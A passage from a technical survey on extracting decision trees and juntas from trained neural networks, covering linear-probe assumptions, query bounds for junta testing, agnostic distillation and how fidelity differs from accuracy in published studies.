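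The experiment used only random synthetic trees, with random bits as inputs. It therefore doesn't show how well the method works on networks trained on real data, where there may be no small tree that matches the network exactly. Boix-Adserà leaves tests beyond synthetic data to future work.

### Extracting a rule inside a loop

Some simple computations have no small decision tree. Le and Weber consider algorithms on graphs with n vertices, where each vertex holds one bit. In each of l rounds, every vertex updates its bit using a rule that depends on its neighbours' bits, and the answer is the final bit of vertex n. For example, an algorithm can check whether a path joins vertex 1 to vertex n by starting vertex 1 at 1 and the others at 0, then switching a vertex to 1 once any of its neighbours is at 1.

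A tree that decides whether a path of at most two edges joins vertices 1 and n needs at least (3/2)^(n−2) leaves, about 280 million for n = 50. It can output 0 only after checking that the direct edge is missing and that, for every other vertex, at least one of the two edges connecting it to 1 and n is missing. Each leaf labelled 0 therefore covers only a tiny share of the graphs without such a path.

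Le and Weber avoid this problem by extracting only the update rule as a tree and keeping the loop around it, which gives a graph neural network. They assume that, for each condition in the rule's tree, a linear probe can read the answer the full l-round algorithm would give if that condition were the whole rule. Phase one then works as before. Phase two takes much longer, because the rule can differ between vertices and the extraction algorithm has to choose all n trees together.

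For rule trees of size s and depth r, they give a running time polynomial in s^n, 2^(nrl) and the other parameters of Theorem 3.6. They describe this as efficient only when n is fixed, l is constant and r is small. The alternative is to unroll the loop into one large tree and use Boix-Adserà's algorithm, which takes 2^O(r^l) time. With n = l = 6, as in their experiments, and r = 5, nrl is 180 and r^l is 15,625. With r = 2, the exponents are 72 and 64, so keeping the loop has no clear advantage at that depth.

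Their experiments support the assumption less than Boix-Adserà's did. For rules of depth 2 and 3, the source network learned the task perfectly, but probes for the true conditions had average squared errors of 0.21 and 0.33 on new inputs. With a strict bound on the probes' weights, the errors rose above 1. Setting all the weights to zero should give errors no higher than that, so the fitting probably failed, and these errors are weak evidence about the property.

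The extracted networks were correct on about 75% of inputs at depth 2, about 90% at depth 3, and between 63% and 69% at depths 4 and 5, where the source networks reached only 88% and 79%. At depth 2, keeping 200 conditions per level, which meant probing every candidate, gave almost the same accuracy as keeping ten. The errors at that depth must therefore arise later, when the implementation cuts the list down again and assembles the trees.

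The graphs were also small enough to make extraction unnecessary. A graph with six vertices has 15 possible edges and six starting bits, so the source network has about two million possible inputs, and one could run it on all of them.

### Exact encoding and real networks

Because the linear representation property is exact, a network needs at least as many activations as the tree has leaves. Each input reaches only one leaf, so no leaf's condition is a weighted sum of the others.

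Approximate encoding can take far fewer neurons. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that a layer with on the order of a² log M neurons is enough for linear probes to recover each of M features to within a fixed error, if at most a of them are active at once. They also proved that nearly as many neurons are necessary. Decision trees fit this setting well because at most r + 1 conditions, those along one path, are true at a time.

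But the number of neurons in their construction grows as the inverse square of the error, and phase one needs very small errors. The tolerance in the lemma's proof requires a typical error below 1% for a condition with five literals and below 0.03% for one with ten. At that accuracy, the construction would use more neurons than a full tree has leaves.

A network could plausibly build long conditions from short ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that if two features are readable with small error, one more layer can make their AND readable too. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them.

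Researchers have trained linear probes to read many kinds of features from real networks, including the sentiment of a text and the state of an Othello board. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish the claim that some concepts are linear from the claim that all are, and note reported counterexamples to the second. The tree algorithm needs an assumption between these two, that every condition in one particular tree is linear. If a linear probe can't read a condition near the root, the algorithm may be unable to recover any of the tree below it.

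Shi and colleagues also warn that a successful probe doesn't prove that later layers use the feature. This common objection to probing matters less here because the algorithm uses the probes only to shorten its list of candidates, and chooses the tree by comparing it with the network's outputs.

The requirement that one set of weights work on every input is harder to defend. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on the language model Gemma 3 to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed conversations in which an AI system claimed to be conscious or described itself as a god. The probes still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the topic of the conversation they rated false answers as more factual than true ones. This happened even though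 the probes' training data included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers. Some other set of weights might work on every input, but good results on one kind of input don't guarantee it.

An approximate form of the property only requires the weights to have a small average squared error under D. Boix-Adserà considers this form more natural and writes that the guarantees for trees could extend to it. If D isn't uniform, however, it allows large errors on the random bit strings that phase one uses.

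His later work on language models, *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, gives a reason to take that gap seriously. It replaces a layer of a trained model with a mixture of experts, a layer that runs only a few of its many small parts on each input. On activations from real text, the replacement sometimes matched a smaller ordinary layer while using an eighth as many active neurons. On random inputs with the same mean and covariance, it had almost no advantage. If networks likewise encode a tree's conditions only on realistic inputs, phase one would discard the conditions it is meant to find.

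## Networks that only roughly match a small classifier

The junta algorithm's guarantee holds only if the network equals a small junta on every input, and trained networks seldom do. A network may follow a rule on three variables for almost all inputs but break it on a few, for example where many small leftover weights add up. Querying the network gives a good measure of such deviations when they are common, but often misses them when they are rare.

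### Deviations that queries miss

Suppose a network matches a 3-junta except on a share η of all inputs. A uniformly random query misses these inputs with probability 1 − η, so m independent queries all miss them with probability

(1 − η)^m.

If the network differs from the small classifier on one input in a million, 10,000 random queries have a 99% chance of missing every such input. Finding at least one with 99% probability takes about 4.6 million queries.

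The same formula gives an upper bound on η. If the network agrees with the junta on a million random queries, we can be 99% confident that η is below 4.6 in a million. But queries can't prove that η is zero, however we choose them, unless they include all 2^d inputs. If they leave one out, some function agrees with the junta on every query and differs on that input.

### How rare deviations must be for binary search

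A single wrong answer can make a binary search find the wrong variable. To see how rare deviations must be, we count the inputs a search could visit. The search between a and b uses a fixed order of the variables, and every input it queries copies b up to some variable and a after it. With 10,000 variables, there are 10,001 such inputs, including a and b. Since a and b are random, each of these inputs taken by itself is uniformly random, so the network deviates on it with probability η.

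For k = 3, the version of the algorithm that draws new pairs in each phase uses at most 184 pairs. The chance that the network deviates at one or more of the points a search could reach is at most the sum of the chances for each point (the union bound). This sum is at most 184 × 10,001 × η, or about 1.8 million times η. If η is below 5 in a billion, deviations add less than one percentage point to the failure probability.

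This estimate is pessimistic, because the algorithm makes at most 418 queries. Until it queries an input where the network deviates from the classifier, the answers depend only on the three relevant variables. The search may favour some settings of those three, but it leaves the other 9,997 variables random, so no input is more than 2^3 = 8 times as likely to be queried as in a uniform draw. The added risk is at most 418 × 8 × η, so an η of about 3 in a million is small enough to keep it to about 1%.

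Both estimates require a change to the last step, which fills in the truth table by querying the network with all irrelevant variables set to 0. If the network differs from the small classifier on one of those eight inputs, that row is wrong on every run. Setting the irrelevant variables to random values avoids this, and taking a majority vote over several random settings makes each row more reliable.

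The tolerance shrinks quickly as k grows. For k = 20, the first estimate requires η to be below about 6 in 10^15.

If deviations are common, the algorithm fails differently. Suppose the network differs from a 3-junta on 1% of inputs. About four of the 368 queries in the random pairs will then land on such inputs. Many of these will make a pair disagree, and the search may end at a variable outside the junta. The algorithm then keeps adding variables to its list that are relevant to the network, but it misses the simple rule that holds on 99% of inputs.

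These estimates apply when a and b are random bit strings. If a and b are real patient records, a query halfway through the search may resemble neither, for example by combining the age and sex of one patient with the pregnancy history of the other. A network could match a junta on every real patient and still differ from it on such combinations, and the estimates do not bound how often that happens.

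### Testing whether a network is close to a junta

Testing whether the network is close to any k-junta takes far fewer queries than extracting one. A junta tester must accept each k-junta with probability at least 2/3 and reject, with at least the same probability, each function that is *ε-far* from the k-juntas, meaning that every k-junta differs from it on at least a fraction ε of inputs. It may give either answer for all other functions.

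Eric Blais's 2009 tester uses on the order of

k log k + k/ε

queries, a bound that Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017), in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing*, compare with their own results. The number of inputs d doesn't appear, because a tester has to count the relevant variables but doesn't have to name them. Like the tester described earlier, Blais's runs binary searches over random blocks of variables. The number of blocks depends only on k and ε, and the tester rejects once it has found k + 1 that affect the output. For k = 20 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 2,100 queries before constant factors, whether the network has ten thousand inputs or ten billion. Recovering a 20-junta takes millions.

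Known lower bounds leave little room to improve on this. Bshouty and Haddad list bounds of order k log k and 1/ε, and Chen, Servedio and colleagues showed that a tester that fixes all its queries in advance needs about k^(3/2)/ε queries. Bshouty and Haddad's own tester uses about k · 2^k + 1/ε queries, which is better when ε is very small. For k = 3 and an ε of one in a million, it needs about a third as many queries as Blais's, again ignoring constant factors.

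A single pass is weak evidence, since a tester may, with probability up to 1/3, accept a function that is ε-far from every k-junta. Five independent passes reduce that bound to about 0.4%. They are good evidence that some k-junta matches the network on more than a 1 − ε share of uniformly random inputs, but they don't identify its variables or truth table, or rule out deviations on less than an ε share of inputs. A rejection by Blais's tester proves that the network is not a k-junta, but the network may still be very close to one.

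Closeness on random bit strings also may not imply closeness on real data. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) defines a tester that can query any input but measures distance under an unknown distribution D, from which it can draw samples. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) points out that such a tester can be built from two older tools, an ordinary junta test on uniform inputs and a *self-corrector*. If the network passes the junta test, it is close to some junta on uniform inputs. The self-corrector can then compute that junta's value at any input x using about 2^k queries, even if the network differs from the junta at x. Finally, the tester compares the network with the corrected values on samples from D. This takes on the order of 2^k/ε queries.

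Choosing queries adaptively removes the exponential factor. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019) gives a polynomial-time tester that works for any D and makes about k/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bshouty and Haddad report that without adaptivity, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 2^(k/3).

Even these testers may reject a network that matches a junta on all real data, because they only have to accept functions that are juntas on every input. In an earlier example, the network computed "x1 or x2 or x3", and D produced only three inputs, on which the output always equalled x2. This network is not a 1-junta, but it isn't far from one under D, so a tester for 1-juntas may accept or reject it.

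*Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024) calls the standard testing model "extremely brittle" because it requires an exact match. A *tolerant* tester must accept functions within distance ε₁ of a k-junta and reject those that are ε₂-far from every k-junta, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. Running it with different pairs of distances gives an estimate of how far the network is from the nearest k-junta, which is usually what someone with a trained network wants to know.

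Tolerance requires many more queries when k is large. For queries fixed in advance, *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds of roughly 2^√k. According to *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (2026), the best known adaptive tester needs about 2^(k^(1/3)) queries for a fixed gap between ε₁ and ε₂, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The best known lower bound is k^Ω(log(1/(ε₂ − ε₁))), which is only polynomial in k when the gap is fixed, so nobody knows whether polynomially many queries are enough. A quantum tester needs only about k log k queries, up to a constant factor, if ε₂ is more than four times ε₁, but it would have to run the network on a quantum computer. None of these counts depends on d.

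### Finding the best tree when none fits exactly

When no small tree matches a network exactly, the natural goal is agnostic distillation, which means finding a tree whose error is within ε of the best small tree's.

This guarantee is useful only if some small tree matches the network closely. If every 100-leaf tree disagrees with the network on at least 30% of inputs, an algorithm can meet the guarantee with a tree that is too inaccurate to use for understanding the network. Boix-Adserà writes that decision trees and very small circuits are almost certainly insufficient for language models, because these models memorise more information than a limited-size tree or circuit can hold. He suggests other target classes, including one that combines a large memory bank with a circuit that has limited access to it.

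On uniform inputs, the extended Fourier method and the 2021 search over influential variables have such guarantees. The Ehrenfeucht–Haussler algorithm doesn't, because it looks for a tree that fits every example in its sample, and a few examples where the network deviates from a small tree can rule out every tree of low rank. In Boix-Adserà's algorithm for reading activations, the second phase doesn't need a perfect match, but the first phase can find the best tree only if the activations encode that tree's conditions, which is less likely when the network doesn't compute the tree.

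Agnostic distillation also needs more samples from D. If some tree matches the network exactly, the algorithm can discard any tree that makes a mistake on the sample. If none does, it has to compare error rates. Distinguishing two rates that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, compared with 1/ε in the exact case. For 100-leaf trees on 100 bits, with ε = δ = 0.01, standard bounds give about 67,000 samples in the exact case and about 13 million in the agnostic case. The network labels these samples, so no human has to.

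For some target classes, the number of samples needed grows with the number of possible inputs. Boix-Adserà proves this with an example in which the source always outputs 0. The inputs form m pairs, and each function in the target class outputs 1, and so is wrong, on exactly one input of every pair. The distribution D makes one input in each pair slightly less likely than the other, so the best function outputs 1 on the less likely inputs. Even an algorithm that knows everything about the source has to learn from samples which inputs those are. This is like flipping m slightly biased coins to find out which side each one favors.

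The theorem gives a minimum of m/(20,000ε²) samples for ε up to 0.01. With 20-bit inputs, m is 524,288, so the minimum at ε = 0.01 is about 262,000 samples. Each additional input bit doubles this minimum. The published statement allows a failure probability δ of up to 1/2, but the proof shows only that an algorithm with fewer samples fails with probability at least 1/70, so it covers only δ below 1/70.

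Querying the network or reading its weights does not help here, because only D is unknown. Small trees avoid this problem because there are relatively few of them, whereas the target class in the example contains 2^m functions.

In ordinary agnostic learning, the VC dimension determines how many samples are needed, up to a constant factor. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Boix-Adserà looked for a similar measure for agnostic distillation. Since the source is known, the algorithm can ignore some target functions. For example, it can ignore a tree that is wrong everywhere another tree is wrong, and on other inputs too, because no distribution makes it the better choice. The VC dimension of the remaining functions gives an upper bound on the number of samples, but this bound can be infinite even when the algorithm needs no samples.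 Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out that agnostic distillation is equivalent to a problem for which earlier work had ruled out any such measure, in a certain technical sense.

### When the learner must check its own inputs

Queries help agnostic learners much less when the input distribution D is arbitrary. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* describes a 2009 result that any class learnable agnostically with queries under every distribution can also be learned from random examples alone. Queries do help when inputs are uniform, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The difference arises because an agnostic learner is promised nothing about the function outside the data, so answers to queries there may be unrelated to the inputs that matter.

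*Testable* learning, described earlier, lies between these two cases. The learner must return a near-optimal hypothesis if the distribution is uniform, but may reject any other distribution instead. Learning juntas in this setting still takes about d^k time, even with queries, if learning sparse parities with noise is hard.

The proof uses such a learner to solve a problem that involves no queries: given uniformly random inputs with labels, decide whether the labels follow a k-junta or are coin flips. For simplicity, assume the junta outputs 0 and 1 equally often. We create a random function f by flipping a coin for each input the first time we need its value. We keep only the examples whose label equals f(x), give those inputs to the learner as its samples from D, and answer its queries with f.

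If the labels are coin flips, the inputs we keep are still uniformly random, so the learner must return a hypothesis. The hypothesis is wrong on about half of new inputs because it cannot predict our coin flips. If the labels follow a junta, f equals the junta on every input we kept, so the learner must either return a hypothesis with a small error or reject the distribution. We can therefore tell from its response which kind of labels we have.

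The query answers were all coin flips, so they carried no information about the junta. A fast testable learner with queries would therefore give a fast way to tell juntas from noise using examples alone, which would give a fast way to learn juntas from examples. To find the relevant variables, we replace the first variable with random values, then the first two, and so on, until the labels look like noise. A variable must be relevant if randomising it makes a clear difference.

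For juntas, the paper shows that the same lower bound holds even if the learner may return a hypothesis whose error is any constant multiple of the best possible, plus ε. A second theorem needs no assumption about noisy parities. It shows that no efficient algorithm that uses queries only to estimate averages, such as influences, can be a testable learner for juntas or decision trees. The Fourier method and the 2021 tree search are both algorithms of this kind.

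The function in the proof matches a junta on every input that D produces and is random everywhere else, which is an extreme case of a realistic concern. A trained network is unlikely to behave randomly on inputs outside its data, so the theorem doesn't show that querying real networks is useless. But any guarantee for an efficient algorithm has to assume something about how the network behaves on those inputs.

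Queries still help a testable learner return an actual tree. Earlier testable learners used random examples and returned other kinds of predictors. The algorithm by Bun and colleagues uses queries and returns a small tree in about the same time. Without queries, their method also returns a tree, but the tree's error can be up to three times the best possible, plus ε. If the best tree is wrong on 5% of inputs, the guaranteed error is at most 5% + ε with queries and 15% + ε without them.

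### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how often an extracted model agrees with the network, and accuracy is how often a model agrees with the true labels. Many studies report only accuracy, which puts an upper limit on fidelity. If the two models' accuracies differ by 15 percentage points, they must disagree on at least 15% of inputs. Similar accuracies give very little information about fidelity, because two yes/no classifiers that are each right 70% of the time can agree on every input or disagree on as many as 60% of them.

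Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik built an influential query-based extractor, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s, and Boix-Adserà cites their work among early attempts to turn networks into trees. TREPAN grows a tree from the top down, using the network to label its examples. Few training examples reach the deeper nodes, so TREPAN uses a model of the training data to generate more inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path, and queries the network on them. It expands the leaf where the estimated gain in fidelity to the network is largest. TREPAN has no guarantee like those for uniform inputs, but its queries resemble real data more than random bit strings do.

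Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, generated 40,000 polynomials of degree five and trained networks to predict whether each had one, three or five real roots. The networks received 63 features computed from the coefficients. They then trained decision trees to reproduce the networks' predictions. On new polynomials, the trees agreed with the networks 98.9% of the time. The trees' balanced accuracy, which gives the three classes equal weight, was 84.6%, compared with 87.0% for the networks.

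The trees relied almost entirely on one feature, which the authors had designed. It is the number of sign changes between consecutive values of the polynomial at its critical points (where the slope is zero). The main rule in the best tree predicts one real root for no sign changes, three for one change, and five for two or more.

This rule is short enough to check by hand, and it is wrong. A polynomial of degree five with five different real roots has four critical points, whose values change sign three times. One with only two sign changes has three real roots, but the tree predicts five. High fidelity doesn't rule out such a mistake or show that the network makes it too. All polynomials have equal weight in the fidelity score, so a tree could disagree with the network on an entire class that makes up less than 1.1% of them and still have a fidelity of 98.9%.

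The extraction still produced better trees than ordinary training did. Trees trained on the true labels had a balanced accuracy of 68.2% with the same 63 features and 59.9% with the raw coefficients alone, while networks reached 84.3%. The study therefore gives no evidence that a small tree over the raw coefficients could match the network, and the high fidelity depended on people supplying the right feature.

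### Fidelity outside the training data

PAC-distillation measures error on the distribution that supplied the samples, and Boix-Adserà leaves open what happens under a different one. In experiments, extracted rules can disagree sharply with the networks when the distribution changes.

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) extracted rules from small networks trained on data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on the patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range, and kept the patients with extreme values for a separate test. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly combined and altered sets of if-then rules, favouring the sets that agreed most often with the network (fidelity), but the published tables give accuracy on the true labels.

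For breast cancer with the 80% split, the network classified every test patient in the middle range correctly, and the rules classified 94.7% of them correctly. The rules' fidelity to the network on these patients must therefore also have been 94.7%. On patients with extreme values, the network's accuracy fell to 75.9% and the rules' accuracy fell only to 90.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of these patients.

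The paper concludes that the rules captured general principles that hold beyond the training range. That is an improvement for diagnosing patients but a serious problem for auditing the network, because someone who read the rules would have no warning that the network is wrong on almost a quarter of unusual patients.

In the quintic study, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub made a related comparison with polynomials of degree four. They trained decision trees on the exact algebraic quantities that determine the number of real roots, and networks on the raw coefficients. When the test coefficients were up to ten times larger than in training, the trees' accuracy stayed at 100% while the networks' fell from 95.4% to 83.1%. The trees were trained on the true labels rather than on a network's predictions. Because they were always right, they disagreed with a network wherever it was wrong, which made them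 a poor model of it. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub didn't test whether the tree extracted from the quintic network kept its high fidelity on larger coefficients.

Distillation often isn't meant to reproduce a network. Suh and Jha (2026) used it in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* to train small networks of logic gates on 20 datasets. Their training objective combines the original network's outputs with the true labels. On a dataset of liver patients, the best logic network's balanced accuracy rose from 59.4% to 74.9% with distillation, compared with 79.3% for the original network. On two datasets, a logic network outperformed the original network, so the two must disagree on some inputs. The paper doesn't report fidelity.

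This table gives the measured fidelity for the quintic study and the values that the published accuracies imply for the others:

| Test | Network's accuracy | Extracted model's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quintic polynomials, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub | 87.0% (balanced) | 84.6% (balanced) | 98.9%, measured |
| Breast cancer, middle 80%, Kodavanti and colleagues | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
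| Breast cancer, extreme values, same split | 75.9% | 90.9% | At most 85% |
| Diabetes, extreme values, same split | 69.2% | 70.0% | Between 39% and 99% |
| PDAC dataset, best logic network, Suh and Jha | 83.7% (balanced) | 56.8% (balanced) | At most 73%, averaged over the classes |

In the diabetes row, the two accuracies are almost equal, yet they are compatible with nearly any fidelity.

High fidelity doesn't single out one extracted model. Two trees can each match a network on 98% of inputs and reach the same prediction through different tests. Boix-Adserà cites two studies which found that distillation needs a significant amount of data before repeated runs on new samples consistently return the same model.

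### Rules extracted from random queries alone

Someone auditing another organisation's network may not have access to its training data. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this situation by creating as many artificial patients as there were real ones, drawing a random value for each feature from its observed range. They labelled the artificial patients with the network, evolved rules to match those labels, and tested the rules on real patients.

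The new rules were less accurate than those evolved on real inputs in all nine tests on middle-range patients. Accuracy fell from 89.9% to 82.4% for breast cancer with the 95% split, but only from 71.2% to 70.5% for diabetes with the 90% split. On patients with extreme values, the new rules did worse in eight tests and equally well in the ninth.

The study's explanation is that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that the rules had to imitate it there too. A short list of rules can describe only a limited amount of behaviour, and fitting it to random combinations of measurements uses some of that capacity on patients who don't exist. These rules may well have matched the network better than the others did on random inputs, but the study doesn't report that comparison. More queries would make the rules fit the network more closely on random inputs, but those inputs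 still wouldn't resemble real patients.
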